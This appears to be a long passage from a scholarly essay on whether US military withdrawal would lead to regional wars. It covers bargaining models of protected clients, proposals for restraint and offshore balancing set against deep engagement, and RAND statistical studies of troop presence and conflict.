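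This is the simplest version of the emboldened client, a protected state that bargains harder because someone else will bear part of the danger. Scholars often compare this behavior to insurance, which can make the insured less careful, and advocates of American restraint accuse several real allies of it. But hard bargaining is not enough to cause war. When both sides trusted the promise, B cut its offer from 60 to 20 and A accepted. Rupen Cetinyan argued similarly in 2002 that outside support should mainly change the terms of a settlement and have little effect on whether the parties fight. His argument fails when the two sides judge the support differently. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) considers commitments whose effect on the protégé raises the likelihood of conflict more than deterring the adversary lowers it. In the example, this happens when the client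 trusts the promise more than its adversary does.

The example gives some support to Monteiro's case against partial withdrawal, for a reason he did not stress. The trouble arises when a guarantee remains on paper but troop cuts or careless speeches make only one side doubt it. Ending the guarantee openly would remove the disagreement, though B would lose more of the oilfield. Ending it would not help where power is shifting, because A would attack an unprotected B.

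### What models of third-party intervention add

In the example, B arms visibly. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) instead models a weaker party, the challenger, that can arm in secret before it bargains with a stronger rival. The rival can make a generous offer, which the challenger always accepts, or a low one, which the challenger accepts only if it is unarmed. An armed challenger fights if the offer is low. Either side could exploit a predictable opponent, so the challenger arms some of the time and the rival risks the low offer some of the time.

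In this model, the chance of war is the cost of arming divided by the sum of two amounts: the value that a war against an armed challenger destroys, and the increase in the challenger's expected payoff from war when it arms. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and arming costs 7. An armed challenger would win 40 percent of the time in a war that destroyed 20, and an unarmed one would win 20 percent of the time in a war that destroyed 10. War is then worth 32 to the armed challenger (40 percent of the remaining 80) and 18 to the unarmed one (20 percent of the remaining 90), a difference of 14. The chance of war is 7 ÷ (20 + 14), or about 21 percent.

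Outside help can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on its form. Help that raises only the armed challenger's chance of winning, from 40 to 45 percent, cuts the risk of war to about 18 percent, because the rival becomes more afraid of making a low offer. Help that raises only the unarmed challenger's chance, from 20 to 25 percent, increases the risk to about 24 percent. Giving both kinds of help leaves the risk slightly higher than at the start. A promise to repair some of the war damage, whether or not the challenger had armed, also makes war more likely. Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that unconditional support does embolden clients, but that support which adds to a client's own efforts can make peace more likely.

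Cheaper weapons also make war less likely in their model. If arming costs 5 instead of 7, the chance of war falls to about 15 percent. The challenger arms no more often, but the rival makes the generous offer more often. They suggest that discounted American arms sales to Taiwan may therefore help to keep the peace. This seems to imply that a protector that wants to leave should sell weapons to the ally it leaves behind. The two-period example implies the opposite, because B's arming provokes the attack there. The results differ because of timing. In Meirowitz and colleagues' model, the challenger finishes arming before the rival can act, but a real delivery of aircraft or missiles may take years and leave the rival time to strike.

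In the model, inspections also help. If inspectors discovered the truth about the challenger's arms a quarter of the time, the risk in the illustration would fall by half, to about 10 percent. A protector with bases and intelligence officers in a region often knows what its allies are building and can tell their neighbours. The region loses some of that knowledge when the protector leaves.

An attacker can also make the protector less likely to intervene by seeking only limited gains. A protector that would go to war to stop a conquest may not do so over a border district, so a weakening guarantee may first fail to deter small seizures of territory.

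Neighbours whose protector has left may still have a common enemy. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* analyses coalitions that won a war together. In 12 of 26 such coalitions since 1815, at least two members later fought each other. In the model, a shift in power among the winners can lead to war, but a threat from a strong defeated enemy can keep the peace among them. Japan and South Korea might be in a comparable position if American forces left while both feared China, although they would not be victors guarding a settlement.

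### What the example leaves out

The numbers are invented. The model shows which combinations of power, cost and belief lead to war, but not how common those combinations are. Nobody can directly observe the most important number, the probability A assigns to the protector acting.

The example assumes that handing over the oilfield doesn't affect the next war, but territory often does. If B gives up a mountain pass to keep the peace, A becomes more likely to win a war and can demand more. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, gradual gains don't cause war, because the weaker side always does as well by conceding a little more as by fighting. War can follow when one concession makes a rival much stronger at once. By Powell's calculation, if fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits, the rival's chance of winning must jump by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain.

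Peace also costs nothing in the example after the protector leaves, but in practice the neighbours would have to pay for forces to deter each other. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if keeping up its defences forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and that they might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started one. In the example, if tomorrow's forces cost each side more than 10, war today would cost less overall than peace, even with no shift in power. An ally's burden grows when a protector that was paying for its defence leaves.

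The example represents the protector only as a cost of 40. The protector never decides whether to fight and has no wars of its own to avoid, so the example can't test Monteiro's prediction about the unipole's own wars. The example also has only two neighbours, so it leaves out alliances and buck-passing.

Finally, the model treats A and B as single, calculating players. Real governments contain rivals who want office, and leaders may gain from a war that harms their citizens. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose to fight when victory would help it stay in power, even if the state as a whole would do better by settling. A protector's departure might remove the foreign support that kept such leaders in office, or it might give them a national emergency to exploit.

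## Restraint and offshore balancing, and whether the prediction applies to them

Scholars who want the United States to do less abroad mostly argue for restraint or for offshore balancing. Advocates of restraint would end most American alliances and bring the troops home, because they think these commitments draw the country into unnecessary wars. Advocates of offshore balancing would leave regional defence to local states and send American forces only if one state was about to dominate its region. Neither group goes quite as far as the complete disengagement Monteiro had in mind, so it is unclear how much of his prediction applies to them.

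### What each proposal would keep

In "Come Home, America" (1997), Eugene Gholz, Daryl Press and Harvey Sapolsky argued that the United States should leave its allies in Europe and Asia and make no promise to return. They thought a foreign war would threaten vital American interests only if an aggressor could conquer its neighbours quickly, gain enough strength from those conquests to attack the United States across an ocean or cut it off from world trade, and overcome the nuclear weapons of the other great powers. They did not believe that any state could do all this. Wohlforth summarises these conditions in *Theory, Counterfactuals, and the US Grand Strategy Debate*. He quotes the proposals at length, but he opposes them because he wants to keep the alliances.

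The Persian Gulf is an exception. In 2010 Gholz and Press named three events there that would call for quick American intervention even after a pullback: an invasion across a border, an attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz, and unrest inside Saudi Arabia. They thought air power would probably be enough to stop an invasion or reopen the strait, but ground troops might have to return.

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, would also end the current alliances without promising to return, according to Wohlforth's reading of his book *Restraint* (2014). But Posen would keep a navy able to control the world's oceans, enough forces to go back to Europe or Asia if necessary, and looser partnerships with some former allies. In 2013 he proposed cutting American ground forces by half and air and naval forces by a quarter to a third.

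Christopher Layne's "From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing" (1997) helped popularise the term offshore balancing, but his version is close to restraint. He wanted to end American commitments to defend western Europe, Japan and South Korea, and above all to keep the United States out of any future war between great powers. Wohlforth cites the article alongside works on restraint.

John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt proposed a smaller withdrawal in "The Case for Offshore Balancing" (2016). They would hand NATO over to the Europeans and keep American forces out of the Gulf in peacetime, but keep them in Asia because they doubted that China's neighbours could contain it alone. Elsewhere, American troops would arrive only when local states could not stop a potential regional hegemon, and would go home afterwards.

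Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center argues in *First Among Equals* (2025) that American predominance is giving way to a world of several major powers, and that the United States should adapt to this instead of trying to reverse it. She would have Europeans take over most of their own defence and would keep the United States active in Asia, with its partners there doing more of the work.

| Proposal | Alliances kept | Forces kept abroad | What would bring American forces back |
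|---|---|---|---|
| Gholz, Press and Sapolsky | None in Europe or Asia | None in Europe or Asia | A conqueror able to threaten American territory or trade; for Gholz and Press, also an emergency in the Gulf |
| Layne | None of the main ones | Few or none | A state about to dominate Eurasia that others cannot stop |
| Posen | None of the current ones, but some looser partnerships | Few, apart from the navy | No promise to return, but the means to do so |
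| Mearsheimer and Walt | Those in Asia | Strong forces in Asia | A potential regional hegemon that local states cannot contain |
| Ashford | Most, with allies doing more | Fewer in Europe, more emphasis on Asia | Judged case by case |

Wohlforth's main complaint about offshore balancing is that its advocates don't say when the United States should leave a region or return to it. In the early 1990s, China's economy was less than a quarter the size of Japan's, so the strategy seems to imply that American forces should have left Asia then. Yet Walt has written that an offshore balancer would have spent those years strengthening its Asian alliances. If the troops had left, they would presumably have to return now, and Wohlforth doubts that Asian governments would readily open their bases to a country that had recently abandoned them. Those governments first accepted American troops because of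 the Second World War and the Cold War.

This objection seems to me sound for Mearsheimer and Walt's version.

The prediction applies less to Gholz, Press and Sapolsky's proposal, because their conditions for going to war are so strict that other governments could safely assume the United States would not intervene.

### What Monteiro's theory implies for them

Monteiro doesn't count offshore balancing as disengagement. He files it under defensive dominance, along with two more active strategies, selective engagement and collective security.

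Offshore balancing fits this category badly. An offshore balancer defends only one of the three parts of the status quo that defensive dominance protects, the distribution of power, and only against a very large change. It would let a border move or a former ally change sides as long as no state came close to dominating the region. It would also usually stay out of regional quarrels that a dominant unipole would settle. Monteiro's prediction of regional war therefore applies to the regions it leaves, which are Europe and the Gulf in Mearsheimer and Walt's version, and Asia as well in Layne's.

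Monteiro also expects wars between the unipole and hostile minor powers to continue after a partial withdrawal. But such a war starts only if the unipole decides to stop a minor power that is arming or testing its limits. Monteiro argues that a dominant unipole would object because a nuclear-armed opponent limits its influence, may set off regional arms races and could encourage others to resist. An offshore balancer has given up much of that influence and cares less about regional arms races. Walt, for instance, argues that ten states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945 without disaster. Hostile states might still arm out of fear, as Monteiro says, but Washington would have less reason to attack them.

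Of the four wars that Monteiro counts between 1990 and 2011, an offshore balancer would probably have stayed out of Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, since neither Serbia nor Iraq was about to dominate an important region. It would probably have fought in Afghanistan, because the attacks of September 2001 struck American territory. It might well have expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991, since an invasion across a border is one of Gholz and Press's reasons for returning to the Gulf.

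That would halve the number of wars but cut casualties and spending by more than half. Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth, in *Don't Come Home, America*, calculated that the Iraq war accounted for 67 percent of American casualties and 64 percent of the budget cost of all the country's wars since 1990. Afghanistan accounted for about a quarter of each.

Monteiro's categories also support Mearsheimer and Walt's choice of regions, though he does not discuss it. China and North Korea, the East Asian states most hostile to the United States, both have nuclear weapons, and he considers war between the unipole and such states very unlikely. All four of the wars he discusses took place elsewhere. His theory implies that an American government could keep its Asian alliances at little risk and avoid most of its wars by leaving the Middle East. That conclusion depends on nuclear deterrence holding over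 Taiwan, where a war would be far worse than any of the four.

| Strategy | Where it makes room for wars among others | Wars the United States could still expect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete disengagement | Every region but its own | Few or none |
| Restraint with an exception for the Gulf | Europe and Asia | Interventions in the Gulf |
| Mearsheimer and Walt's offshore balancing | Europe and the Middle East | Interventions in the Gulf, or a return to Europe |
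| Deep engagement | Few places, as far as major powers are concerned | Recurrent wars with hostile minor powers |

Offshore balancing allows both kinds of war, as Monteiro says, but it would probably lead to fewer American wars than the United States fought after 2001. His stronger claim, that a mixed strategy compounds the problems of leaving and staying, doesn't follow from his argument.

Uncertainty about when the dominant power will intervene is a better reason to worry about offshore balancing. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would not oppose him. Monteiro notes that American leaders had not decided whether they would, and that Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, reportedly persuaded President George H. W. Bush to fight. A strategy of intervening only when the regional balance is about to collapse encourages the same mistake, because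 the attacker and the intervener may disagree about when that is.

If Ashford is right that several major powers can now act as sponsors, Monteiro's theory doesn't strictly apply, and a state the United States left might turn to another sponsor.

### The case for staying

The main alternative to these proposals is deep engagement, the policy of keeping American alliances and forward-based forces in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. Its defenders agree with much of Monteiro's forecast about what would follow a withdrawal. Both sides, like Monteiro, argue from theory and support their forecasts with selected historical cases.

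Brooks and colleagues accept the idea of the American pacifier, and add that guarantees give Washington influence over its allies. After a withdrawal, they expect more arms races, more proxy wars, more states with nuclear weapons and a faster erosion of American military superiority. The United States and its more than sixty allies accounted for about 80 percent of the world's military spending when Brooks and colleagues wrote in 2012. Washington can press these allies not to sell advanced weapons to its rivals, as it has done with the arms embargo on China since 1989.

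They add an economic argument. They cite officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, who told them that South Korea accepted changes to its trade agreement with the United States partly because it did not want to damage the alliance. They also think America's military role helps keep the dollar the world's main reserve currency, which lets the United States borrow more easily. The evidence on trade comes from officials who had worked on these relationships and had reason to think them valuable.

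The historian Hal Brands makes a similar case but concentrates on the supposed savings. In *The Limits of Offshore Balancing* (2015), he argues that advocates exaggerate the benefits of withdrawal and play down its dangers. A country that might have to fight its way back into a region still needs the ships, aircraft and troops to do so. *Retrenchment Chic*, a shorter version of his argument published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cites a RAND estimate that moving two squadrons of F-16 fighters from Italy to the United States would cut their operating costs by only 6 percent a year.

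Full withdrawal would save more. Benjamin Friedman and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, estimated in 2011 that ending every guarantee, bringing all troops home and shrinking the forces to match would save about $900 billion over ten years. Brooks and colleagues accept that this is a significant sum but note that few advocates of withdrawal propose withdrawing that completely. They also doubt that the savings would make the country richer, citing economic research that has found no reliable link between military spending and slower growth.

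Brands gives most weight to how hard it is to come back. The United States stayed out of Europe's and East Asia's security arrangements before each world war and then had to fight to restore the balance. Mearsheimer and Walt draw the opposite lesson from the same wars, because the United States joined late, let others do most of the fighting and emerged stronger both times. They are right about American power, but the Second World War killed about 70 million people, by Wohlforth's figure, including some 400,000 Americans. An engaged United States might have prevented the war, in which case joining late did more harm, even to Americans, than staying engaged would have.

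Brands concedes to his opponents that American troops in Saudi Arabia were a principal cause of al-Qaeda's attacks on American targets, and that the occupation of Iraq attracted more terrorism. But he expects withdrawal to solve only part of the problem. Militants also resent American support for Israel and for Arab dictators, and a United States without its own forces in the region might rely on both even more.

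### Whether local states would keep the balance

Advocates of restraint reply that the states left behind would protect themselves. They argue that defending territory is now much easier than conquering it, that nuclear weapons deter invasion, and that threatened states will arm or find allies. Japan, for example, is rich and protected by the sea, and it could probably build nuclear weapons quickly.

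Defenders of deep engagement doubt that states balance so reliably and expect buck-passing. Even Posen admits that cooperation becomes harder as more states have to take part. Brooks and colleagues worry that European governments would spend too little and cooperate too badly to handle a conflict like the Balkan wars of the 1990s, though they don't expect the great powers of western Europe to fight each other again. They are more pessimistic about the Middle East and most pessimistic about East Asia. They also point out that governments want prestige and influence as well as safety, so states that nobody threatens may still compete.

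Asia is an awkward case for offshore balancers. Mearsheimer wrote in 2011 that China's neighbours were not strong enough to contain it alone, which is why he would have the United States stay there. But if defence is easy and nuclear weapons deter, Wohlforth asks, why couldn't Japan and South Korea hold off China without American help? If they couldn't, it is harder to be confident that states in other regions could defend themselves. Mearsheimer and Walt can answer that China is much stronger relative to its neighbours than Russia is relative to Europe. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the size of the threat and does not explain how China would come to dominate Japan without conquering it.

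The more serious problem is that balancing does not guarantee peace. The coalition against Nazi Germany eventually balanced it by fighting a world war. Advocates of restraint have a strong case that no state could conquer a whole region today, but Monteiro predicted regional wars, and local states could fight several of those while preventing a hegemon from emerging.

### Whether protected clients are the reckless ones

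Advocates of restraint also argue that American protection emboldens small allies and so causes some of the conflicts it is meant to prevent. Posen compares such allies to reckless drivers. On this view, withdrawal would make them more careful and keep the United States out of wars it had no interest in.

Brooks and colleagues reply that it is hard to find a clear case of an ally dragging a great power into a war against the great power's own interests. They cite the political scientist TongFi Kim, who found that governments usually write alliance treaties that leave them a way out. They also argue that alliances let the stronger partner restrain the weaker one. At the end of the Korean War, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to keep fighting to unify the country, and the United States gave him a defence treaty partly to get him to accept the armistice.

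Taiwan worries advocates of restraint more than any other case. In 2002–03 and again in 2007–08, the United States opposed Taiwanese steps towards formal independence and encouraged other governments to criticise them, while also criticising China's military build-up and strengthening its own defence ties with the island. No war followed, which suggests that a protector can restrain a client and deter its rival at the same time. These episodes also suggest that the client needed restraining, since a government without American support might never have taken those steps.

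The likely effect of withdrawal depends on whether the client can fight without its patron. Taiwan could hardly risk provoking China alone, so losing American protection would probably make it more cautious. Israel is a nuclear power that can defeat most of its neighbours unaided, so an American departure would remove a source of restraint and might make it more willing to strike first. The argument that protection makes clients reckless works best for weak states, which are also the most likely to suffer if a neighbour exploits their weakness.

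A related argument is that having powerful forces tempts American leaders to use them. Brooks and colleagues accept that forces stationed abroad create more opportunities for war, but say the argument rests almost entirely on the Iraq war. They predicted in 2012 that the United States would learn from that war, as it had from Vietnam. Their prediction concerned large ground wars, so it does not rule out air attacks such as the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. An offshore balancer that kept a powerful air force and navy could give in to the same temptation.

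### What a distant war costs a neutral

Advocates of restraint argue that even if withdrawal led to more wars, the United States could stay out of them at little cost. Gholz and Press made this case in "The Effects of Wars on Neutral Countries" (2001). When a war interrupts trade, companies find other suppliers, routes and customers. Neutral countries can also gain by selling to the countries at war, as the United States did from 1914 to 1917, when orders from Britain and France produced a boom after an initial financial shock. Gholz and Press concluded that the world economy tends to absorb disruption instead of spreading it, so preserving peace abroad by force costs more than it is worth.

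Brooks and colleagues call Gholz and Press's analysis strong but object that it relies heavily on the First World War. Companies now spread production of a single item across several countries, and a factory may have no substitute for a missing part. Taiwan, for instance, makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, which no other country could quickly replace. Brooks and colleagues accept Gholz and Press's point that most sea routes have workable alternatives, and both sides treat the Strait of Hormuz as an exception.

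Friedman and Logan estimate that full withdrawal would save about $90 billion a year, a little under 0.6 percent of American output at the time. If a regional war cost the United States 5 percent of a year's output, withdrawal would cancel those savings by raising the annual chance of such a war by about 11 percentage points. If the war cost 20 percent, an increase of about 3 points would be enough. By this rough calculation, restraint looks financially worthwhile if it risks only ordinary regional wars, but not if it risks a war that would wreck world trade. Mearsheimer and Walt's version would save much less, so a smaller increase in the risk of war would cancel the savings.

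The calculation covers only money. It leaves out any American wars that withdrawal prevents, and that omission favours staying. It also leaves out nuclear war. According to Wohlforth, advocates of restraint see little danger to the United States from a nuclear war abroad if no American allies or troops are involved. This is the weakest part of their case, because smoke and fallout from such a war could harm countries that took no part.

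### Who accepts more war as the price

Advocates of withdrawal disagree about whether Monteiro's prediction is true. Defensive realists, who think most states can protect themselves without threatening others, are the most optimistic. They expect the major states of Europe and Asia to manage without an American presence, because conquest is expensive and governments can show that their intentions are peaceful. If they are right, withdrawal need not lead to regional war.

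Mearsheimer accepts much of the forecast. Brands quotes him describing the United States as a "night watchman" in Europe and warning of "big trouble" if it left. Layne also took the possibility of war seriously, since one of his chief aims was to keep the United States out of it. Gholz, Press and Sapolsky deny that any state could conquer a whole region, but their argument doesn't require the regions to be peaceful, because they think most foreign wars matter little to Americans. Friedman and Thrall wrote in 2018 that most foreign events are "basically irrelevant" to the country's security.

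Evidence that withdrawal leads to regional wars would greatly weaken the defensive realists' case but barely affect Gholz and Press's. The dispute with Gholz and Press is over how much such wars would hurt Americans and whether other people's losses should matter.

Scholars on both sides rarely address the losses of other countries directly. Brooks and colleagues defend deep engagement because it serves "narrow U.S. national interests", and Wohlforth asks which strategy gives the United States the most security and prosperity for the fewest lives and the least money. Neither discusses whether a state that could have prevented a war is partly responsible for the deaths in it.

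Robert Pape, who favours keeping American forces offshore, supported the 2011 intervention in Libya. He argued for a limited duty to stop governments from killing large numbers of their own people, if the intervening states could do so at little risk to themselves and leave lasting security behind. His standard does not cover wars between states, where intervention is usually far riskier.

One could argue that the United States has a greater responsibility towards its allies than towards states it never protected, because it encouraged its allies to depend on it. In 1975, for example, it pressed South Korea to give up a nuclear weapons programme. Such a responsibility is a reason to withdraw slowly and help allies arm first, but it doesn't oblige the United States to stay forever.

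Monteiro makes the moral question harder by arguing that the unipole's strategy changes who fights but not how much war there is. If he is right, staying engaged would not save lives overall. The United States would fight some of the wars itself and bear direct responsibility for the people its forces killed.

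## Statistical studies of foreign troops, alliances and retrenchment

Statistics can partly test Monteiro's claim. Researchers have no complete American disengagement to study, but the number of American troops in each country has varied widely since 1945, so they can test whether states fought less often when more American troops were nearby. Others have studied great powers that cut their commitments as they declined, and how often alliances drew the United States into conflicts.

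### American troops and other countries' disputes

*U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, by O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues at RAND's Arroyo Center, which the US Army sponsors, compared American troop numbers since the Second World War with the conflicts that states started or suffered. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020) built on that method but separated troops by type, because the original numbers did not distinguish tank crews from office clerks.

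The models estimate the chance that one state will start a dispute with another in a given year. They treat North Korean action against South Korea separately from the reverse, and they include only pairs of states that could realistically fight. Frederick and colleagues count each case as one state acting against another in one year. They found 73 cases of threats to use force between 1946 and 2010, 557 of displays of force, 1,280 of uses of force short of war and 146 of war, which they define as fighting that kills more than 1,000 people in battle in a year. Threats and displays count as low-intensity disputes, and uses of force and wars as high-intensity ones.

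Frederick and colleagues controlled for the balance of military power between the two states, any territorial dispute or alliance between them, and any American alliance or military aid the possible victim had. They used troop numbers from a year earlier, so that a hurried deployment on the eve of a war would not distort the results, and left out troops in countries where the United States was already fighting. Troops in nearby countries counted for less the farther away they were.

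O'Mahony and colleagues found that interstate war was less likely, on average, where American troops were nearby. American allies also started fewer disputes when troops were nearby, which fits Joffe's idea that an outside power restrains its friends as well as their enemies. But low-intensity disputes were more common near American troops. When a country hosted a large American force, its adversaries were more likely to use force against it, though no more likely to go to war.

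These findings support the weaker version of Monteiro's prediction, that withdrawal makes room for war. They also suggest that leaving might reduce border incidents and shows of force. Frederick and colleagues suggest that troops might provoke such incidents because an adversary wants to test how the Americans will react or to show that it isn't afraid, or because hostile forces operating close together sometimes clash by accident.

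Whether troops restrain allies is less certain. Machain and Morgan, in *The Effect of US Troop Deployment on Host States' Foreign Policy* (2013), used data from 1950 to 2005 to test the opposite expectation, that a country hosting more American troops would start more disputes because it felt safer. They also expected it to cut its own army and face fewer disputes started by others. Inkstick, an online foreign-policy magazine, reports in a summary of research on bases that host countries are more likely to start armed disputes with their neighbours. Both results may be right, since O'Mahony and colleagues found restraint where troops were nearby, while Machain and Morgan looked at troops inside the country. A government with an American division on its own soil can be surer of help than one whose neighbour has the division.

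O'Mahony and colleagues found no consistent link between American troops and conflict within states, but American military aid was associated with more repression by recipient governments and more anti-government activity. A withdrawal that ended both the aid and the deployments might therefore make some countries less violent at home, even if it made wars between states more likely.

### Which troops seem to deter

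Frederick and colleagues found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as armoured and artillery units, and little or none for aircraft carriers. This difference matters for proposals that would bring the army home but keep a strong navy and air force.

| American force | Stationed nearby | Stationed inside the threatened country |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ground forces | Fewer high-intensity disputes (clearest evidence) | Fewer high-intensity disputes, but some sign of more low-intensity ones |
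| Light ground forces | Little or no clear effect | More disputes, especially low-intensity ones |
| Ground-based air defence | Fewer disputes, especially low-intensity ones | Fewer low-intensity disputes |

Fighter aircraft based nearby were associated with fewer low-intensity disputes and more high-intensity ones, but not with more wars. The result for light ground forces inside a country depends heavily on Japan, which has hosted many of them, so it may not hold elsewhere.

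Frederick and colleagues think heavy units may deter because they are expensive and slow to move, so they show convincingly that the United States will stay and fight, whereas a carrier can leave within hours. If this is right, Posen's plan to keep command of the oceans while ending the alliances would keep the forces for which the evidence of deterrence is weakest. But the method is least suited to ships, because a carrier's position last year is a poor guide to where it is now, so the models might miss an effect that exists. The Army paid for the research and had an interest in its finding that heavy units deterred best, although the same research found that the Army's light units could make trouble more likely.

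The RAND studies suggest that a unipole might get a better result by moving its troops back within a region than by keeping them at the front line or leaving the region. Moving troops from South Korea to Japan, for example, might preserve much of their effect on war while reducing friction at the border. Monteiro's case against partial withdrawal concerns a different policy, in which a unipole gives up some regions and keeps others.

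Troops stationed farther back may arrive too late. Frederick and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Altman, who counted more than 100 cases over the past century in which an attacker quickly seized territory and hoped that others would accept it. That was nearly ten times the number of gains that states made through long campaigns of threats, which would have given a protector time to act.

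Frederick and colleagues also modelled withdrawals and took those models into account when judging how reliable their results were. The models use the percentage change in American forces between two years and one year before the year in question. They can detect a war that breaks out soon after the troops leave, but not one that comes a decade later, after the neighbours have rearmed.

### Returning in a crisis

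Offshore balancers would answer that American troops can stay at home until they are needed. Frederick and colleagues examined about two dozen crises since 1946 in which the United States rushed forces to help a threatened state. About two-thirds of all international crises led to major clashes or war, compared with just over a quarter of those in which American forces arrived. No crisis escalated when the United States sent ground troops, and only one did when it sent air forces.

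One of the cases they studied closely came in October 1994, when Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait and pulled back after the United States sent forces to stop a second invasion. Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein's government feared American ground troops more than air strikes, because only ground troops could overthrow it.

This supports offshore balancing less than it appears to, because the United States could usually send ground troops quickly only where it already had bases, equipment and ports in use. In 1994, for example, it still had forces in the Gulf, where it had kept them since the 1991 war. An offshore balancer would have closed many of those bases or never opened them. RAND research on American forces and Russia also found that forces were the part of the American presence most consistently linked with deterring Russia, but that their first arrival could make the host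 country a target of Russian hostile measures. Withdrawing troops and later sending them back would create that risk again.

Threatened states that received American crisis deployments were no more likely to achieve their aims than those that didn't. This is nearly the reverse of Cetinyan's argument that outside support mainly changes the terms of a settlement. But the United States may have sent troops mostly to weak states that would otherwise have settled for even less, and two dozen cases are too few for the statistical corrections that Frederick and colleagues used elsewhere.

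### How protection can look harmful

Governments often send troops to places they think are in danger, as the United States did when it put large forces in West Germany and South Korea. A simple comparison will therefore show more conflict in places with American troops, even if the troops reduce it. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

Suppose there are 200 pairs of neighbouring states. Fifty are bitter rivals, and without outside troops each of these pairs has a 40 percent chance of going to war in a given decade. The other 150 get on better and have a 4 percent chance. Suppose also that American troops halve the risk wherever they go, and that Washington sends them to 40 of the rival pairs and to no others.

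| Pairs of neighbours | Number | Chance of war | Expected wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with American troops | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Rivals without troops | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Other pairs, without troops | 150 | 4% | 6 |

Of the 40 pairs with troops, 8 go to war, or 20 percent, compared with 10 of the 160 pairs without troops, or about 6 percent. American troops have prevented eight wars, and bringing them home would raise the total from 18 to 26, but comparing only the two rates would make it look as if the troops more than triple the risk of war.

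Troops can also appear to have no effect on war. If Washington sent them to 20 of the rival pairs and 20 of the others, about 11 percent of pairs would go to war, both among those with American troops and among those without.

Comparing rivals only with rivals corrects this and gives the right answer, a war rate of 20 percent with troops and 40 percent without. But only ten rival pairs have no troops, and they fight only four wars. If two of those wars happened not to break out, the two rates would be equal and the troops would again seem to have no effect. If Washington protected all 50 rival pairs, there would be none without troops to compare them with.

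Researchers can't directly observe how dangerous a rivalry is, so Frederick and colleagues estimated how likely the United States was to send troops to each country, given that country's circumstances. They then adjusted for this estimate, called a propensity score, when they compared countries. The score can only reflect information available to researchers, so if American planners sent troops somewhere because of a secret warning, the comparison will still make the troops look less useful than they were.

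Selection can also make troops look better at preventing war than they are, because the United States might keep away from disputes that it expects to turn violent whatever it does. For example, it has stationed few forces in South Asia, where India and Pakistan fought in 1965, 1971 and 1999. Those wars count as wars without American troops nearby, but an American garrison might not have prevented them. The RAND studies take territorial disputes into account, which corrects for some of this bias but not necessarily all of it.

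Because wars are rare, every correction is harder. Frederick and colleagues' data contain 146 cases of war but fewer separate wars, because a war in which ten countries fight one enemy can produce ten or more cases in a single year. A few wars can therefore have a large effect on the estimates. The data end in 2010, so they exclude Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and they record no interstate war after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The results for lesser disputes rest on many more cases, but those disputes matter less to the prediction.

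### Did war decline for other reasons?

Opponents of American bases explain the peace that the RAND studies associate with troops differently. John Glaser of the Cato Institute argues that wars between states have become rarer because defence is easier than conquest, economies depend on one another and attitudes to war have changed. If he is right, the troops happened to be abroad while war was declining for other reasons, and withdrawal would do little harm. He adds that O'Mahony and colleagues concede that they cannot establish cause, and that they could not account for these other influences.

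Comparisons across regions and over time give his argument some support. South America and sub-Saharan Africa have hosted few American forces, yet they have had fewer recorded militarized disputes than East Asia, the Middle East and Europe, where the United States has stationed most of its troops and ships. The United States also had far more ground combat troops and fighter aircraft abroad during the Cold War than afterwards. If those forces had been the main thing preventing wars between neighbours, the cuts of the 1990s should have led to more such wars, but interstate war remained rare.

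Selection weakens the comparison between regions, since quiet regions don't attract garrisons. The comparison over time has a similar weakness. The largest American cuts were in Europe and followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, the enemy the troops were there to stop, so the need for protection fell along with the amount of it. The United States also kept its alliances, so the cuts of the 1990s are weak evidence of what would happen if it ended those alliances.

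Five of the researchers behind the RAND study of troop presence also examined why wars between states had declined. *What Are the Trends in Armed Conflicts*, by Szayna, Watts and colleagues, traces the decline from the late 1960s and draws on earlier research to identify twelve influences on armed conflict. These include the economic ties and international norms that Glaser cites, as well as democracy, territorial disputes and American predominance. American forces abroad and American nuclear weapons, assessed separately, both seemed to have deterred some wars. But the researchers could only partly test this, and they say only that forward forces "may contribute" to the decline.

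So Glaser and the RAND researchers could both be right, since war can decline for several reasons at once. A government thinking of leaving needs to know how much war would return if one of those reasons disappeared. Szayna and colleagues address this indirectly by forecasting the effects of a world depression that begins in 2025, topples governments, damages trade and leads the United States to cut its forces abroad sharply. Their model projects a steep rise in interstate war, but only to about the level of the late Cold War, well below the worst decades of the twentieth century. American cuts are only one part of the scenario, so by this estimate a withdrawal in better times should do less damage. However, the model is based on a century in which no unipole withdrew, so it may underestimate the effects of complete disengagement. A forecast in which China openly challenges the American-led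 order projects much more war, close to the level of the early 1950s.

### The United States' own conflicts

Monteiro also predicts that a unipole that disengages will fight fewer wars itself. The RAND studies offer some support. O'Mahony and colleagues found that the United States was more likely to start militarized disputes where it had troops. Szayna and colleagues found that it sent land forces on interventions more often after the Cold War, even as armed conflict in the world declined. This is roughly what Monteiro would expect of an engaged unipole.

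The link between troops and American-initiated disputes also has a selection problem, as O'Mahony and colleagues point out. The United States may put troops near countries it already expects to fight. The troops would then be a sign of the coming conflict rather than its cause, and withdrawing them might only mean that American forces had to travel farther to fight.

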